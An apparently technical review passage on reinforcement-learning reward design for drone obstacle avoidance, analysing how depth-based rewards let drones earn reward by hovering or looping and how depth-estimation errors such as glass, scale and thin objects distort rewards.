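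Suppose the drone is a disc with a radius of nearly 26 centimetres and the camera at its centre. If it turns left when the pole is 35 centimetres away, the pole is then about 25 centimetres ahead and 25 to the right. One step forward brings the pole level with the drone and 25 centimetres from its centre, which is less than the radius, so the drone hits it. The picture still shows open space, and the reward for that step can be as high as the view allows.

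Malczyk, Kulkarni and Alexis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation*, measured how much a limited view costs. Their simulated drone flew through corridors towards a goal, using a depth camera that covers 86 degrees horizontally. During training the reward came from the simulator's full map, with a penalty for obstacles and unseen space within 40 centimetres in any direction. It therefore covered obstacles outside the picture, and the designs differed in what the policy could see or do. These are the results with 30 obstacles in the corridor:

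| Design | Crashed | Ran out of time | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera | 32.4% | 2.3% | 65.3% |
| Fixed camera, flying only where it points | 19.6% | 8.9% | 71.5% |
| Fixed camera and local map | 4.8% | 9.7% | 85.5% |
| Steered camera | 16.3% | 0.5% | 83.2% |
| Steered camera, flying only where it points | 2.7% | 2.4% | 94.9% |
| Steered camera and local map | 2.6% | 2.0% | 95.4% |

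Even with the fixed camera, only 0.6% of flights crashed when there were no obstacles. In clutter, nearly a third of flights with that camera crashed, although the reward penalised closeness on every side. Correcting the reward is therefore not enough if the policy has no information about what is beside the drone.

The local map stores the positions of obstacles after they leave the camera's view. It covers a cube 2.1 metres across, divided into 10-centimetre cells. With a fixed camera, adding the map reduced crashes more than any other single change, but more flights ran out of time. The map also needs a steady estimate of the drone's recent movement, which Malczyk and colleagues got from motion sensors and radar on their real drone.

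Steering the camera adds two motors and two more actions for the policy to learn. In a real T-shaped corridor, the drone with the steered camera and map pointed its camera into the side branch before flying in, and reached its target. A drone that had a fixed camera and flew only where the camera pointed got stuck in the narrow parts. After Malczyk and colleagues removed two panels to make room, it reached the target but hit something on the way.

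A simpler option is to discourage flight in directions the camera does not cover. Yu and colleagues penalise sideways and backward speed, so the drone tends to face the way it is going. They do not report how much this helps, and the penalty also discourages sidestepping, which may be the quickest way around an obstacle. Even when the drone faces forward, its camera may not show what is ahead. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier system whose camera follows the commanded motion. That system rarely flew much faster than three metres per second, probably because tilting hard to speed up or brake points the camera at the ground or the sky.

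### Speed and direction

A distance of one metre is safe for a hovering drone but dangerous for one flying at the obstacle at two metres per second. None of the window rewards treats the two cases differently. One remedy is to base the reward or penalty on time to collision instead of distance.

NTNU ARL's *Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL)*, a documentation page from a robotics group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes such a term. The group's drone measures distances with LiDAR. For each laser ray, the program divides the measured range $r$ by the speed at which the drone is moving along that ray:

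$$\text{TTC} = \frac{r}{\mathbf{v}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{u}}}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the drone's velocity and $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ is the direction of the ray. If the drone isn't approaching along that ray, the time is infinite. The program takes the shortest time over all rays and subtracts $3e^{-\text{TTC}^2}$ from the reward. The penalty works out to 0.05 at two seconds, 1.1 at one second and 2.3 at half a second.

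This term would penalise the obstacle from the first example, which is one metre ahead and 23 centimetres to the side. At two metres per second, the time is 0.53 seconds and the penalty is 2.3. But the formula does not test whether the drone will hit the object. An obstacle one metre ahead and half a metre to the side would miss the AR.Drone by 24 centimetres, but the penalty would be 2.0.

Walls cause a similar difficulty. A drone flying parallel to a wall at distance $a$ never gets closer to it, but the rays that point diagonally forward meet the wall. The shortest time is $2a/v$, on the ray at 45 degrees. In the middle of a hallway 1.5 metres wide, a drone that is not on course to hit anything would lose 1.7 per step at two metres per second and 0.3 at one metre per second. So the term favours slow flight in narrow spaces, which may be sensible. NTNU ARL gives no results for the term on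 its own.

Zhang and colleagues use a related penalty that doesn't apply when the drone is merely flying past a wall. They define $b$ as the exact distance to the nearest obstacle minus a safety margin, and $\dot b$ as its rate of change. The drone loses reward only when $\dot b + \gamma b$ is negative, where $\gamma$ is a chosen constant. For example, suppose $\gamma$ is 1 per second and the drone is one metre outside the margin. Approaching at 0.8 metres per second then brings no penalty, while approaching at two metres per second brings a penalty of 1 before weighting. Flying parallel to a wall outside the margin brings no penalty because $\dot b$ is zero.

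The tests of this safety term used eight simulated scenes that were not used in training, with 50 flights per scene at each speed. The first column of results is for a policy trained without the term and rewarded for progress along the shortest open route to the goal. The last column adds a filter that can change the policy's commands in flight.

| Target speed | Success without safety term | With safety term | With safety term and filter |
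|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 62.25% | 84.5% | 88.75% |
| 5 m/s | 67.75% | 94% | 100% |
| 7 m/s | 56.25% | 52.25% | 75% |
| 9 m/s | 43.75% | 37.25% | 47.5% |

The safety term helped a lot at the two lower speeds and hurt slightly at the two higher ones. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that small control errors use up the margin at high speed, and that a policy has trouble learning such strict limits from rewards alone.

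They also tried doubling the margin around obstacles to 0.4 metres and treating any entry as a collision. At five metres per second, the success rate was 87.08%, against 92.5% with the speed-dependent term, and the drone's average clearance was smaller, at 0.89 metres against 0.92. The wider margin closed off narrow passages that the drone could have used.

### A filter that overrides the policy

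The filter works during flight, after training has finished. At each step it compares the policy's command with the nearest obstacle point in the depth camera's data. It then finds the acceleration closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

$$\ddot B + \alpha_1 \dot B + \alpha_0 B \ge 0$$

where $B$ is the squared distance to that point minus the square of a safety radius. Dots stand for rates of change, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_0$ are positive constants. The drone may approach the obstacle, but it has to slow its approach as $B$ gets near zero. If the policy's command already meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone. The calculation takes about 0.09 milliseconds on average, so it adds almost no delay.

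In complex simulated scenes, the filter corrected the policy's commands on 13.06% of control steps. It helped most at seven metres per second, where success rose from 52.25% to 75%. Zhang and colleagues found that at low speed the filter can cancel the drone's forward motion, because the policy's commands are gentler and a correction of a given size changes them more. They think the remaining failures at three metres per second came more from drones getting stuck than from unsafe flight. Larger constants make the filter more cautious and increase the risk of getting stuck.

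A filter also doesn't change the learned policy. If a drone had learned from a centre-window reward to fly close past chairs, the filter would have to correct the same mistake on every flight, and could do so only when the obstacle was in the camera's data. Zhang and colleagues' drone succeeded in 64 of 100 simulated flights among dense moving obstacles. Most of the failures happened when an obstacle approached from a blind spot.

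## Can a drone earn this reward without flying anywhere?

In an open room, a drone can earn this reward while staying in one place, and it may earn more that way than by flying. NAVREN-RL's reward is the centre-window distance after each action, plus a third of the difference between the two sides if the action was a turn. Neither part depends on how far the drone has flown.

The calculations below use the earlier invented scale, on which each metre up to ten counts for 0.075. They assume that each window gives the exact distance in its own direction and that the side windows point 45 degrees off centre.

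### Turning in an open room

Suppose the drone hovers in the middle of a round room eight metres across. The estimated distance is four metres in every direction, so every turn earns 0.300, however many it makes. A step forward earns 0.281, the next earns 0.263, and the reward keeps falling as the drone approaches the wall.

The drone can earn even more beside a wall. If it hovers half a metre from the wall and looks straight across the room, it sees 7.5 metres. Turning 45 degrees shortens the view to 5.6 metres and earns 0.42, with no penalty from the side term for losing the longer view. Turning back restores the 7.5-metre view, which earns 0.56, and the side term adds 0.14 because the drone has turned towards the more open side. The drone can repeat these two turns indefinitely, for an average of 0.56 per step.

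*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes how bonuses that repeat at every step can favour longer episodes or delayed endings. NAVREN-RL's reward is positive at almost every step without a virtual crash, so a drone that hovers safely keeps collecting it.

### The same reward in a corridor

A drone flying forward down a long corridor keeps a long view ahead, while a 45-degree turn points it at a nearby wall. The table gives the calculated average reward per step for three behaviours. The corridors are 1.5 metres wide, and a drone flying back and forth turns round half a metre from each end.

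| Behaviour | Round room, 8 m across | Closed corridor, 10 m long | Closed corridor, 20 m long | Corridor with 10 m always in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning in the middle | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Flying back and forth, or onwards | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Turning left and right towards the longest view | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

In the room and the short corridor, the behaviour that earns the most reward of the three covers no ground. Flying earns slightly more than hovering in the 20-metre corridor, and much more where the view never shortens. The proxy reward therefore matches the true objective in some buildings but not others, and a designer who tested it only in a long hallway might miss the problem. These averages are a good guide to the return only when the discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1. With a lower $\gamma$, the drone's starting position matters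 more.

A simpler reward from the same research group has the same weakness. In *Transfer and Online Reinforcement Learning in STT-MRAM Based Embedded Systems*, Yoon, Anwar and colleagues (2019) used only the average depth in a centre window, computed from a stereo camera. Their drone could fly forward or turn by 25 or 55 degrees to either side. The smaller turn makes hovering more rewarding, because the depth ahead drops less when the drone turns. Beside the wall of the round room, the drone could turn back and forth between views of about 7.5 and 6.9 metres.

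### How clipping creates ties

NAVREN-RL's training also clips Q-values, the network's forecasts of return, to between −1 and 1. The target for each update is

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \text{clip}\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),\, -1,\, 1\big)$$

Anwar and Raychowdhury added the clipping to keep the Q-values from growing without limit. But with rewards of this size, the Q-values reach the upper limit quickly. If a drone earns 0.3 per turn and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the Q-value rises from 0.3 to 0.597 to 0.891 over three rounds of updates, then reaches the limit of 1 in the fourth.

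Once the best action from the next picture has a value of 1, the target for the current action is $r + \gamma$, clipped at 1. Every action whose reward is at least $1 - \gamma$ then has the same target, 1.

NAVREN-RL's definition of the return only requires $\gamma$ to lie between 0 and 1, and PEDRA leaves the value to the user. Singla and colleagues used 0.99 for a drone with a similar set of three actions. The table shows how $\gamma$ affects the ties.

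| $\gamma$ | Reward needed to score 1 | View needed if there is no side term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.33 m |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.67 m |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.13 m |

At 0.99, the view needed is shorter than the 27 centimetres that trigger a virtual crash. A forward step that avoids a virtual crash therefore scores 1 if the drone can continue safely from there. A turn on the spot in the middle of a room also scores 1. In the long corridor, a forward step earns 0.75 and the turn towards the wall earns 0.08, but both score 1.

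Clipping thus removes the advantage of both hovering in a room and flying in a corridor. Actions that lead to a virtual crash still score lower, so the network can learn to avoid obstacles, but small errors in the network determine which of the safe actions the drone takes. The drone could get stuck, because the trained policy always chooses the same action for the same picture. If it chooses left for one view and right for the next, the drone will alternate between them until something in the scene changes.

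A designer could instead multiply every reward by $1 - \gamma$, which keeps the return between −1 and 1 without clipping. This would remove the ties between actions, but in the round room hovering would again earn more than flying. PEDRA lets users turn clipping off.

### Drones that stayed in place

In NAVREN-RL, Anwar and Raychowdhury count ten steps of turning left and right as a failed flight, which suggests that hovering was a problem. The rule doesn't show whether the side term or the ties caused this, or whether the network had learned poorly from its few thousand data points. Thomas and colleagues' early drone is clearer evidence, because it collected rewards by rotating on the spot.

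Singla and colleagues say that a drone "wobbles" when it makes a long sequence of left and right turns without changing position. Their drone earns a reward for distance from the nearest obstacle, plus an extra 0.5 whenever it chooses to go straight. With no obstacle within 1.5 metres, the total works out to 1 for a turn and 1.5 for a straight step. Because of the bonus, a straight step that leaves the nearest obstacle 90 centimetres away earns as much as a turn in open space.

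In a simulated hallway with two bends, Singla and colleagues' drone used 0.0571 watt-hours per metre, 23% less than the 0.0743 used by the method of Xie and colleagues. The two methods also differ in memory, so the bonus may not explain all of the saving. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that favouring straight flight could cause trouble at intersections, where the drone has to turn.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Towards monocular vision-based autonomous flight through deep reinforcement learning*, still describe Singla's method as prone to zigzag motion and Xie's as prone to spinning, and they blame the reward function in both cases. This is a remark in their introduction, not a measurement, but they also ran a relevant experiment.

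### A near-obstacle reward applied everywhere

Kim and colleagues' simulated drone can fly at 0.8 or 0.4 metres per second or stop, and it can turn while stopped. Far from obstacles, it earns a constant 0.4 plus a reward for speed. Near an obstacle, the speed reward disappears and the drone earns

$$r = \min\big(0.4,\; d\cos(v) + 0.35\,\text{sgn}(\Delta d)\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle divided by two metres, $v$ is the speed, and $\text{sgn}(\Delta d)$ is 1 if that distance has just grown, −1 if it has shrunk and 0 if it has not changed. Kim and colleagues intended this reward to make the drone slow down and move away from danger.

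By calculation, the near-obstacle reward also favours hovering. With the nearest obstacle 1.5 metres away, $d$ is 0.75, and a drone earns the maximum of 0.4 whether it hovers or flies away from the obstacle. If it approaches at 0.8 metres per second, it earns 0.17. A drone travelling through a room has to approach something eventually, so it can't earn more than a stationary drone and will usually earn less.

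The boundary between the two rewards therefore matters a great deal. Kim and colleagues compared a boundary of one metre with one of three metres, which they describe as using the near-obstacle reward only. They tested each setting 35 times from random starting positions, with these average results:

| Map | Distance, 1 m boundary | Reported time | Distance, 3 m boundary | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
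| a | 150.74 m | 1,387 s | 17.08 m | 1,153 s |
| b | 136.38 m | 920 s | 36.76 m | 1,507 s |
| c | 140.18 m | 1,260 s | 17.97 m | 961 s |

On map a, the wider boundary cut the distance by 89% but the time by only 17%. On map b, the drone with the wider boundary stayed in the air 64% longer but flew only about a quarter as far. A designer who measured only time without a collision would have preferred the wider boundary on that map.

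The times reported in seconds may be counts of 0.2-second steps. A controller that always flies straight covers 5.18 metres in 51 "seconds" on map a, which is implausibly slow for this drone. One of the other averages is exactly 2,000, the step limit for a training episode. The comparison between the two boundaries is the same in either unit.

The results for the baseline, which follows Xie and colleagues' method, also contain a labelling error. The comparison of boundaries gives the baseline's distance on map b as 59.86 metres, but the comparison of learning algorithms lists that figure under map d and gives 94.07 metres for map b. The baseline's result on map b is therefore uncertain, but this does not affect the large drop on maps a and c.

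Errors in estimated depth can't explain the drop, because the distances in the reward came from a simulated LiDAR. Kim and colleagues also kept the learning algorithm the same and changed only the boundary, and the drone slowed down as the formula predicts. Slow flight alone doesn't prove that a reward is bad, though, because the algorithm also has a large effect. With an older algorithm called DQN, the drone covered only 28.34 metres on map a in 1,801 reported seconds.

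### Rewarding speed

Xie and colleagues designed their speed reward partly to penalise rotation on the spot. Their ground robot cannot stop, since its lowest speed is 0.2 metres per second, but it can drive in small circles. At 0.4 metres per second and its fastest turning rate of 30 degrees per second, it follows a circle about 1.5 metres across.

Each step around this circle earns a calculated 0.069, compared with 0.080 for a step straight ahead. Over a full episode of 500 steps, circling earns 34.6. Driving straight for the same time would earn 40, but the robot would need 40 metres of clear floor. Since a collision subtracts 10 from the total and ends the episode, circling in any clear patch of floor is a good way to earn this reward.

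In tests in a cluttered room, the robot did settle into loops, though wider ones. It usually followed a similar path, which Xie and colleagues attribute to a reward that favours straight lines over turns. The robot took the loop with the gentlest curve so it could keep its top speed. They add that a policy that always picks the highest-scoring action takes the same action whenever it sees the same scene.

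Whether flying in a loop counts as reward hacking depends on the true objective. A loop is enough if the drone only has to keep moving without collisions, but not if it has to search a building, because it visits nowhere new after the first lap. Anwar and Raychowdhury described their goal in 2019 as "to keep on moving across the environment", which fits either objective. Safe-flight distance, the average number of metres flown before failure, does not distinguish looping from exploring, because the tenth lap counts the same as the first.

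### Potential-based shaping

There is a way to give a drone credit for a better view without letting it collect the credit repeatedly. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved a result about adding a guiding signal to an existing reward. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising each situation is, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step. A step to a more promising situation earns a bonus, and a step back costs about as much. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as subtracting the added potential again in the very next transition.

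If the potential is the scaled view ahead and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the drone turning back and forth beside the wall earns 0.99 × 0.563 − 0.421 = 0.136 for turning to the long view and 0.99 × 0.421 − 0.563 = −0.146 for turning away. The two turns together earn about −0.01, compared with 1.12 under NAVREN-RL's reward.

The cancellation works for any path. Over three steps, the discounted sum of the added terms is

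$$(\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + \gamma(\gamma\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + \gamma^2(\gamma\Phi_3 - \Phi_2) = \gamma^3\Phi_3 - \Phi_0$$

All the potentials between the first and last cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, the total is $-\Phi_0$, which depends only on where the drone started. Every policy gets the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that shaping lowers the optimal Q-value (the best achievable value) of every action in a situation by the same $\Phi(s)$, which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

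*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong. A designer could therefore use estimated depth as a potential, and errors in the estimates could slow learning but would not change which policy is best.

The same guarantee means that shaping cannot repair a wrong underlying reward. If a designer adds $F$ to NAVREN-RL's reward, the behaviour that scored best before still scores best, even if that behaviour is hovering. Using $F$ on its own doesn't help either, because every policy then earns the same total and training has no basis for favouring flight over hovering. The designer has to replace the depth reward with one that expresses the true objective, such as metres flown minus a penalty for collisions, and use depth only as the potential in $F$. However, a real drone with one camera has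 trouble measuring distance flown and detecting collisions.

### What shaping does during training

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested shaping on a simulated agent that crosses a small grid to reach a goal and sees only the squares near it. In one version, the agent earned a bonus for each step closer to the goal but lost nothing for moving away. They calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares was then worth about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal. The agent failed to learn the task in all 20 training runs with this bonus, and its final policy went in loops in almost every test.

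With the same distance in the potential-based form, the agent learned in all ten runs on a grid with one wall, and in seven of ten when a strip of lava replaced the wall. The potential was negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, where it had to be zero, so stepping into lava, which ended the episode, brought an immediate bonus. Halfway to the goal, that step earned about 0.5 from shaping, compared with 0.12 for the best safe step. The bonus cancels out over a whole episode, but early in training the agent died in 53% of episodes, compared with 23% without shaping.

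In some runs, the agent looped even with correct shaping. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the shortest walkable route as the distance and narrowed the agent's view, three of ten runs on the grid with a wall never learned, while all ten runs without shaping learned. To test whether a small bonus that shaping gives at every step was the cause, they shifted the potential to turn the bonus into a penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

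Many recent drone systems avoid the hovering problem by giving the drone a destination and rewarding progress towards it, so turning on the spot earns nothing from that part of the reward. How the reward measures progress still matters. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite Zhang and colleagues' high-speed drone, which never succeeded at nine metres per second when its reward used straight-line distance to the goal. It succeeded in 43.75% of flights at that speed when the reward used distance along the shortest open route.

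## What do errors in estimated depth do to the reward?

The failures described so far would occur even if the distances were exact. A drone with one camera has to rely on a network's estimates, and in NAVREN-RL an overestimate in the centre window raises the reward. Some of these errors average out over many training steps, but others recur whenever the drone faces the same surface, so the drone can learn to seek them out.

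### Right shape, wrong scale

The most common serious error in recent depth networks is one of scale, where the network gets the shape of the scene right but puts everything too near or too far away. In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 4,406 photographs of everyday scenes. They ran seven of the models both with and without the camera's exact settings, for a total of 18 evaluations. They counted an image as a failure if less than half of its pixels had an estimated distance within 25% of the true one.

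Even the best of the 18 evaluations had a failure rate of 7.7%. In 78.8% of all failures, the estimated depth had the right shape and only the scale was wrong. Multiplying every distance in an image by one correct factor would have fixed 98.3% of the failures.

If the estimates in every picture were wrong by the same factor, like the doubled distances in the earlier example, the harm would be limited. But NAVREN-RL's crash threshold does not scale with the readings. On the earlier invented scale, the threshold is about 27 centimetres, and a drone with its camera at the centre touches a flat wall when the camera is 26 centimetres away. If the network overestimates by 20%, which still counts as accurate under the 25% criterion, the reading at contact is 31 centimetres and no virtual crash occurs.

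A scale factor that changes from picture to picture does more damage, because it can change which view earns the most reward. Jiang and colleagues found that scale errors depend on the picture's contents. In paired photographs of a table with and without objects on it, adding the objects reduced the average scale error for 10 of the 11 models. In four recordings of flat surfaces with printed patterns, the models underestimated distance in 43 of 44 combinations of model and recording. These recordings were not paired with matching ones without patterns, so the patterns may not be the cause. If they are, a drone facing a poster would earn less reward than its true distance warrants.

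### Blank walls, glass and thin objects

Jiang and colleagues point out that a photograph of a blank wall could show a wall one metre away or five. A drone about to crash takes this kind of picture. From 27 centimetres away, the AR.Drone's camera sees a patch of wall calculated to be only 46 centimetres wide and 26 high, which may contain no floor line, door frame or furniture. The virtual crash therefore depends on the network's estimates for pictures with very little information about distance.

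A depth camera may not help at this range either. *GPS Denied IBVS-Based Navigation and Collision Avoidance of UAV* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimum distance of 0.3 metres for the RealSense D435i, a small stereo camera that several research drones carry. A designer who fitted one to NAVREN-RL would have to raise the crash threshold above 27 centimetres. The camera is most accurate up to three or four metres, and its depth readings get worse near the edges of the picture.

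*SeeGroup* (2026) explains that a single pixel showing glass can have several correct depths, including the distance to the pane and the distance to whatever is behind it. Most networks give only one. *SeeClear* (2026) found that two leading models, Depth Anything 3 and MoGe-2, often gave transparent surfaces the depth of the background, though they were accurate elsewhere in the image. Its examples are mostly glasses and containers, but a drone facing a glass wall has the same problem on a larger scale. A mirror can cause a similar error, because a reflected room looks much like a real one.

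*Seeing and Seeing Through the Glass* (2025) tested leading models on 1,500 pictures of transparent objects, and they performed poorly. Further training on computer-generated pictures of such objects improved their performance substantially, so better training data can reduce the problem.

Networks also blur the edges of objects, giving the pixels there a distance between the object's and the background's. On a cabinet, this affects only the outline, so the nearest pixels in a window still come from the cabinet's front. But a thin rod is nearly all edge, so the blur can affect its whole width. The 7-millimetre rod in the earlier example covers about 2.6 pixels at one metre. If the network spread it over five pixels and mixed in a wall at four metres, the average estimated distance of those pixels would be 2.4 metres.

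A policy can fail to detect thin obstacles even when the depth map contains them. Hong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *CMRL*, flew simulated drones among cylinders 1 to 5 centimetres thick. They ran eight repetitions of 500 flights at each layout density. Their basic policy, which receives depth images compressed by an encoder, succeeded in 26% of flights. Success rose to 63% when they trained the encoder to reproduce a depth map with obstacle edges widened to allow for the drone's size, and to 77% when they also added memory of earlier images.

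### What average scores leave out

Researchers usually report two scores for a depth network. One is the mean relative error, which is each pixel's error divided by the true distance, averaged over the pixels. The other is the share of pixels whose estimate is within 25% of the true distance. Both scores vary greatly between test sets. *MetricAnything* (2026) reports a mean relative error of 8.5% in one of its indoor tests, while *FoundationGeo* (2026) found much larger errors when it compared well-known models on several benchmarks.

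There are fewer tests for drones. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Metric Depth Estimation via Monocular Visual-Inertial Rescaling for Autonomous Aerial Navigation*, start with a relative depth map from a small version of Depth Anything V2. Their program tracks corners from one picture to the next and combines the tracks with motion-sensor data to find the distances to scattered points. It then fits a curve that converts the whole relative map to metres. The table gives their results in three simulated places for one of the curves they tested.

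| Source | Model and scene | Mean relative error | Pixels within 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FoundationGeo* | UniDepth on the ETH3D benchmark | 56.9% | 14.9% |
| *FoundationGeo* | MoGe-2 on KITTI street scenes | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Rescaled depth in a mine | 12.8% | 84.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | Rescaled depth in a sewer | 10.9% | 88.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Rescaled depth among outdoor trees and pillars | 44.6% | 60.7% |

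Scale is also the main problem at high altitude. *OrthoTrack* (2026) tested seven models on computer-generated aerial views from 26 to 1,145 metres above the ground. The best model had a mean relative error of 30%, and correcting the scale of each picture separately reduced this to 1.4%.

A depth network can have a low average error and still make a mistake that greatly changes a window reward. In the earlier example, a pole one metre away fills 2% of a window, in front of a wall four metres away. At a global depth of 6 metres, the window covers 4% of the picture, so the pole covers 0.08%. If the network misses the pole and gives its pixels the wall's distance, the share of accurate pixels falls by only 0.08 percentage points and the mean relative error rises by 0.24 points. But with $n$ at 2, the window reading goes from one metre to four, and the reward for that view quadruples.

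Averages over many pictures can also hide rare but severe failures. Jiang and colleagues report that MoGe-3, a newer version of MoGe-2, had almost the same average share of accurate pixels on two benchmarks, 92.6% and 92.7%, but failed on 0.3% of the images in one and 5.5% in the other. A designer who wants to use a network for a window reward would learn more by measuring its errors on the nearest few per cent of pixels in the centre window, with overestimates counted separately.

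Some drones can fly with imperfect depth. Yang and colleagues' real drone computed depth 15 times a second and avoided two pillars in an industrial tunnel. Wang and colleagues' drone used only relative depth, at about four pictures a second, and steered around two cylinders. When that drone flew without the depth network, a person had to step in and land it. Both systems use depth to steer, but neither computes a training reward from it.

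### An overestimate inside NAVREN-RL

Suppose a drone hovers 50 centimetres from a glass panel, with a wall five metres behind the glass. It flies forward 25 centimetres, and its hull touches the panel. On the invented scale, the reward for this step depends on whether the depth network detects the glass.

| | Network detects the glass | Network gives the background depth |
|---|---|---|
| Centre window after the step | 0.25 m | 5.25 m |
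| Scaled distance | 0.019 | 0.394 |
| Virtual crash | Yes | No |
| Reward | −1 | 0.394 |

The program stores the second outcome as an ordinary, successful step. The same depth estimate determines both the reward and the virtual crash, so nothing in the stored record contradicts the estimate. The program also doesn't add the extra −1 records that follow a virtual crash. The reward has no input from a contact sensor, so hitting the glass doesn't lower it.

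An overestimate can also shrink the windows, because their size depends on the global depth. If the network overestimates a whole scene by 50%, a global depth of 4 metres becomes 6, and the centre window narrows from 29% of the picture to 20%. One metre ahead, the window then reaches 17 centimetres to either side instead of 25. A chair edge 20 centimetres to the side is now outside the window, even though it is in the drone's way.

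Underestimates can instead cause a virtual crash in open space. The program then adds records with a reward of −1 for flying forward from there. The drone may learn to avoid a passage it could have used, which reduces the ground it covers but doesn't cause a collision.

Anwar and Raychowdhury trained and tested their drone in two places, one of which was a hallway with glass walls that narrows to about 1.5 metres. They do not report how accurate the estimated depth was there. They used a depth network that other researchers published in 2016. Xie and colleagues' network, which produced the very inaccurate depth mentioned earlier, was based on the same design.

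After training, the drone flew an average of 71.9 metres from five starting points in that hallway, so the glass did not make training useless. This may be because the view along the hallway was longer than the view through its walls. The published results do not show whether the drone ever earned high rewards for facing the glass.

### Random errors and errors that repeat

Suppose a drone can fly in one of three directions with equal true clearance. Its clearance estimate for each direction has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. If the drone picks the direction with the largest estimate, it overestimates the clearance there by about 0.25 metres on average, because the largest estimate usually has a positive error. With 25 directions, the number of actions in Anwar and Raychowdhury's 2019 simulator, the average overestimate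 is about 0.59 metres.

If the error changes each time the drone estimates depth for the same view, more training reduces the problem because the drone can average the estimates. But an error that depends on the place or the texture is the same in every estimate, so averaging doesn't reduce it. The table gives the calculated overestimate for the direction that looks best.

| Estimates averaged for each direction | New error each time, 3 directions | New error each time, 25 directions | Same error each time, 25 directions |
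|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 m | 0.59 m | 0.59 m |
| 25 | 0.05 m | 0.12 m | 0.59 m |
| 100 | 0.03 m | 0.06 m | 0.59 m |

When two directions have equal clearance, it doesn't matter which one the drone chooses. But if one has a clearance of 1 metre and the other 1.3 metres, the same errors make the worse direction look better about 24% of the time. If these errors repeat in the same places, a drone that learns from them will keep choosing the worse direction there. NAVREN-RL's second copy of the network does not prevent this, because both copies learn from the same rewards.

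Errors in single pixels have the opposite effect, because the program averages the smallest distances in each window. If every pixel of a flat wall four metres away had an independent error of 0.3 metres, the nearest 2% of the pixels would average about 3.3 metres, making the drone more cautious. This effect does not protect against a wrong scale or a missed glass panel, because those errors change all the pixels in the window together.

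*Learning UAV Flight Aggression under Map Uncertainty*, a student project by Bhattacharya, Konkimalla and Sanghvi at the University of Pennsylvania, documents a drone exploiting a repeatable error in a collision detector. They trained a simulated drone to fly past boxes to a goal. Their simulator did not pass on collisions to the training program, so they wrote a detector that used the exact depth image. The detector sometimes missed the collision when the drone flew into a box at a right angle to its surface. The reward was 100 for reaching the goal and −100 for a detected collision.

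One of their policies used this flaw "quite frequently", flying straight through the box. The depth was exact, so the case shows the effect of a faulty crash test rather than of errors in estimated depth. Bhattacharya and colleagues replaced the detector with one that reported a crash whenever the drone entered a block of space around the box. All their policies then had low success rates, including those that had not used the flaw. They suspect that the drones needed more training and that the new detector may have been too strict.

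### Keeping estimated depth out of the reward

The most direct remedy is to compute the reward from the simulator's exact information, as most of the recent systems described earlier do. Yu and colleagues, like Hong and colleagues, give their policies depth images but take the collision penalty from the simulator.

Suppose that one in ten views that look open contains a glass panel within the drone's next step. With Xie and colleagues' reward, a step straight ahead earns 0.08 and a collision earns −10, so flying forward when the view looks open earns an average of −0.93. The policy can't tell which views contain glass, but this reward strongly favors slowing down or turning away. NAVREN-RL's reward would be about 0.39 whether or not there was glass.

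This remedy works only for obstacles that exist in the simulator. If the designer builds rooms without glass, the drone never loses reward for flying at glass. Even if the rooms include glass, the pictures must contain enough clues for the policy to recognise it. Otherwise the drone can only become cautious about every similar view, including views of open space.

A designer training a drone in a real building could put LiDAR on it during training and remove it afterwards. The reward would be calculated from the LiDAR readings, and the policy would learn from the camera. This avoids the scale errors of a depth network but adds weight during training. It may not solve the problem of glass and mirrors. Jiang and colleagues note that the laser scanner used for one of their benchmarks got no reading from highly reflective surfaces. If a program treated a missing reading as open space, the reward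 would again be high in front of an obstacle.

Yang and colleagues' rescaling is an option when the drone has only a camera and motion sensors. It corrects errors in scale, the largest source of failures. When the program has to choose between neighbouring pixels, it takes the nearest one to avoid placing an obstacle too far away. But the method needs at least ten tracked points, and a blank wall has few corners to track. If the drone faces a window, many of the tracked corners may belong to the room behind the glass. The program would then fit its curve to accurate distances to objects in the room instead of the distance to the glass.

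### Training with imperfect depth

Adding noise to the input, as Xie and colleagues did, prepares a policy for depth estimates that fluctuate, but it doesn't change the reward. If a designer computes the reward from estimated depth, the drone still gets a higher reward wherever the estimate is too large.

Random noise and blur also differ from the errors of a real depth system. Noise may make a wall look rough, but it won't make a wall half a metre away look like an open room. Stereo cameras, for example, have trouble with plain surfaces, reflections and areas that only one lens can see, and leave gaps in the depth image. Yu and colleagues trained a policy on exact depth and tested it on simulated stereo depth, with 80 flights for each version.

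| Training and test | Success |
|---|---|
| Exact depth in training and test | 92.5% |
| Exact depth in training, stereo in test | 40.0% |
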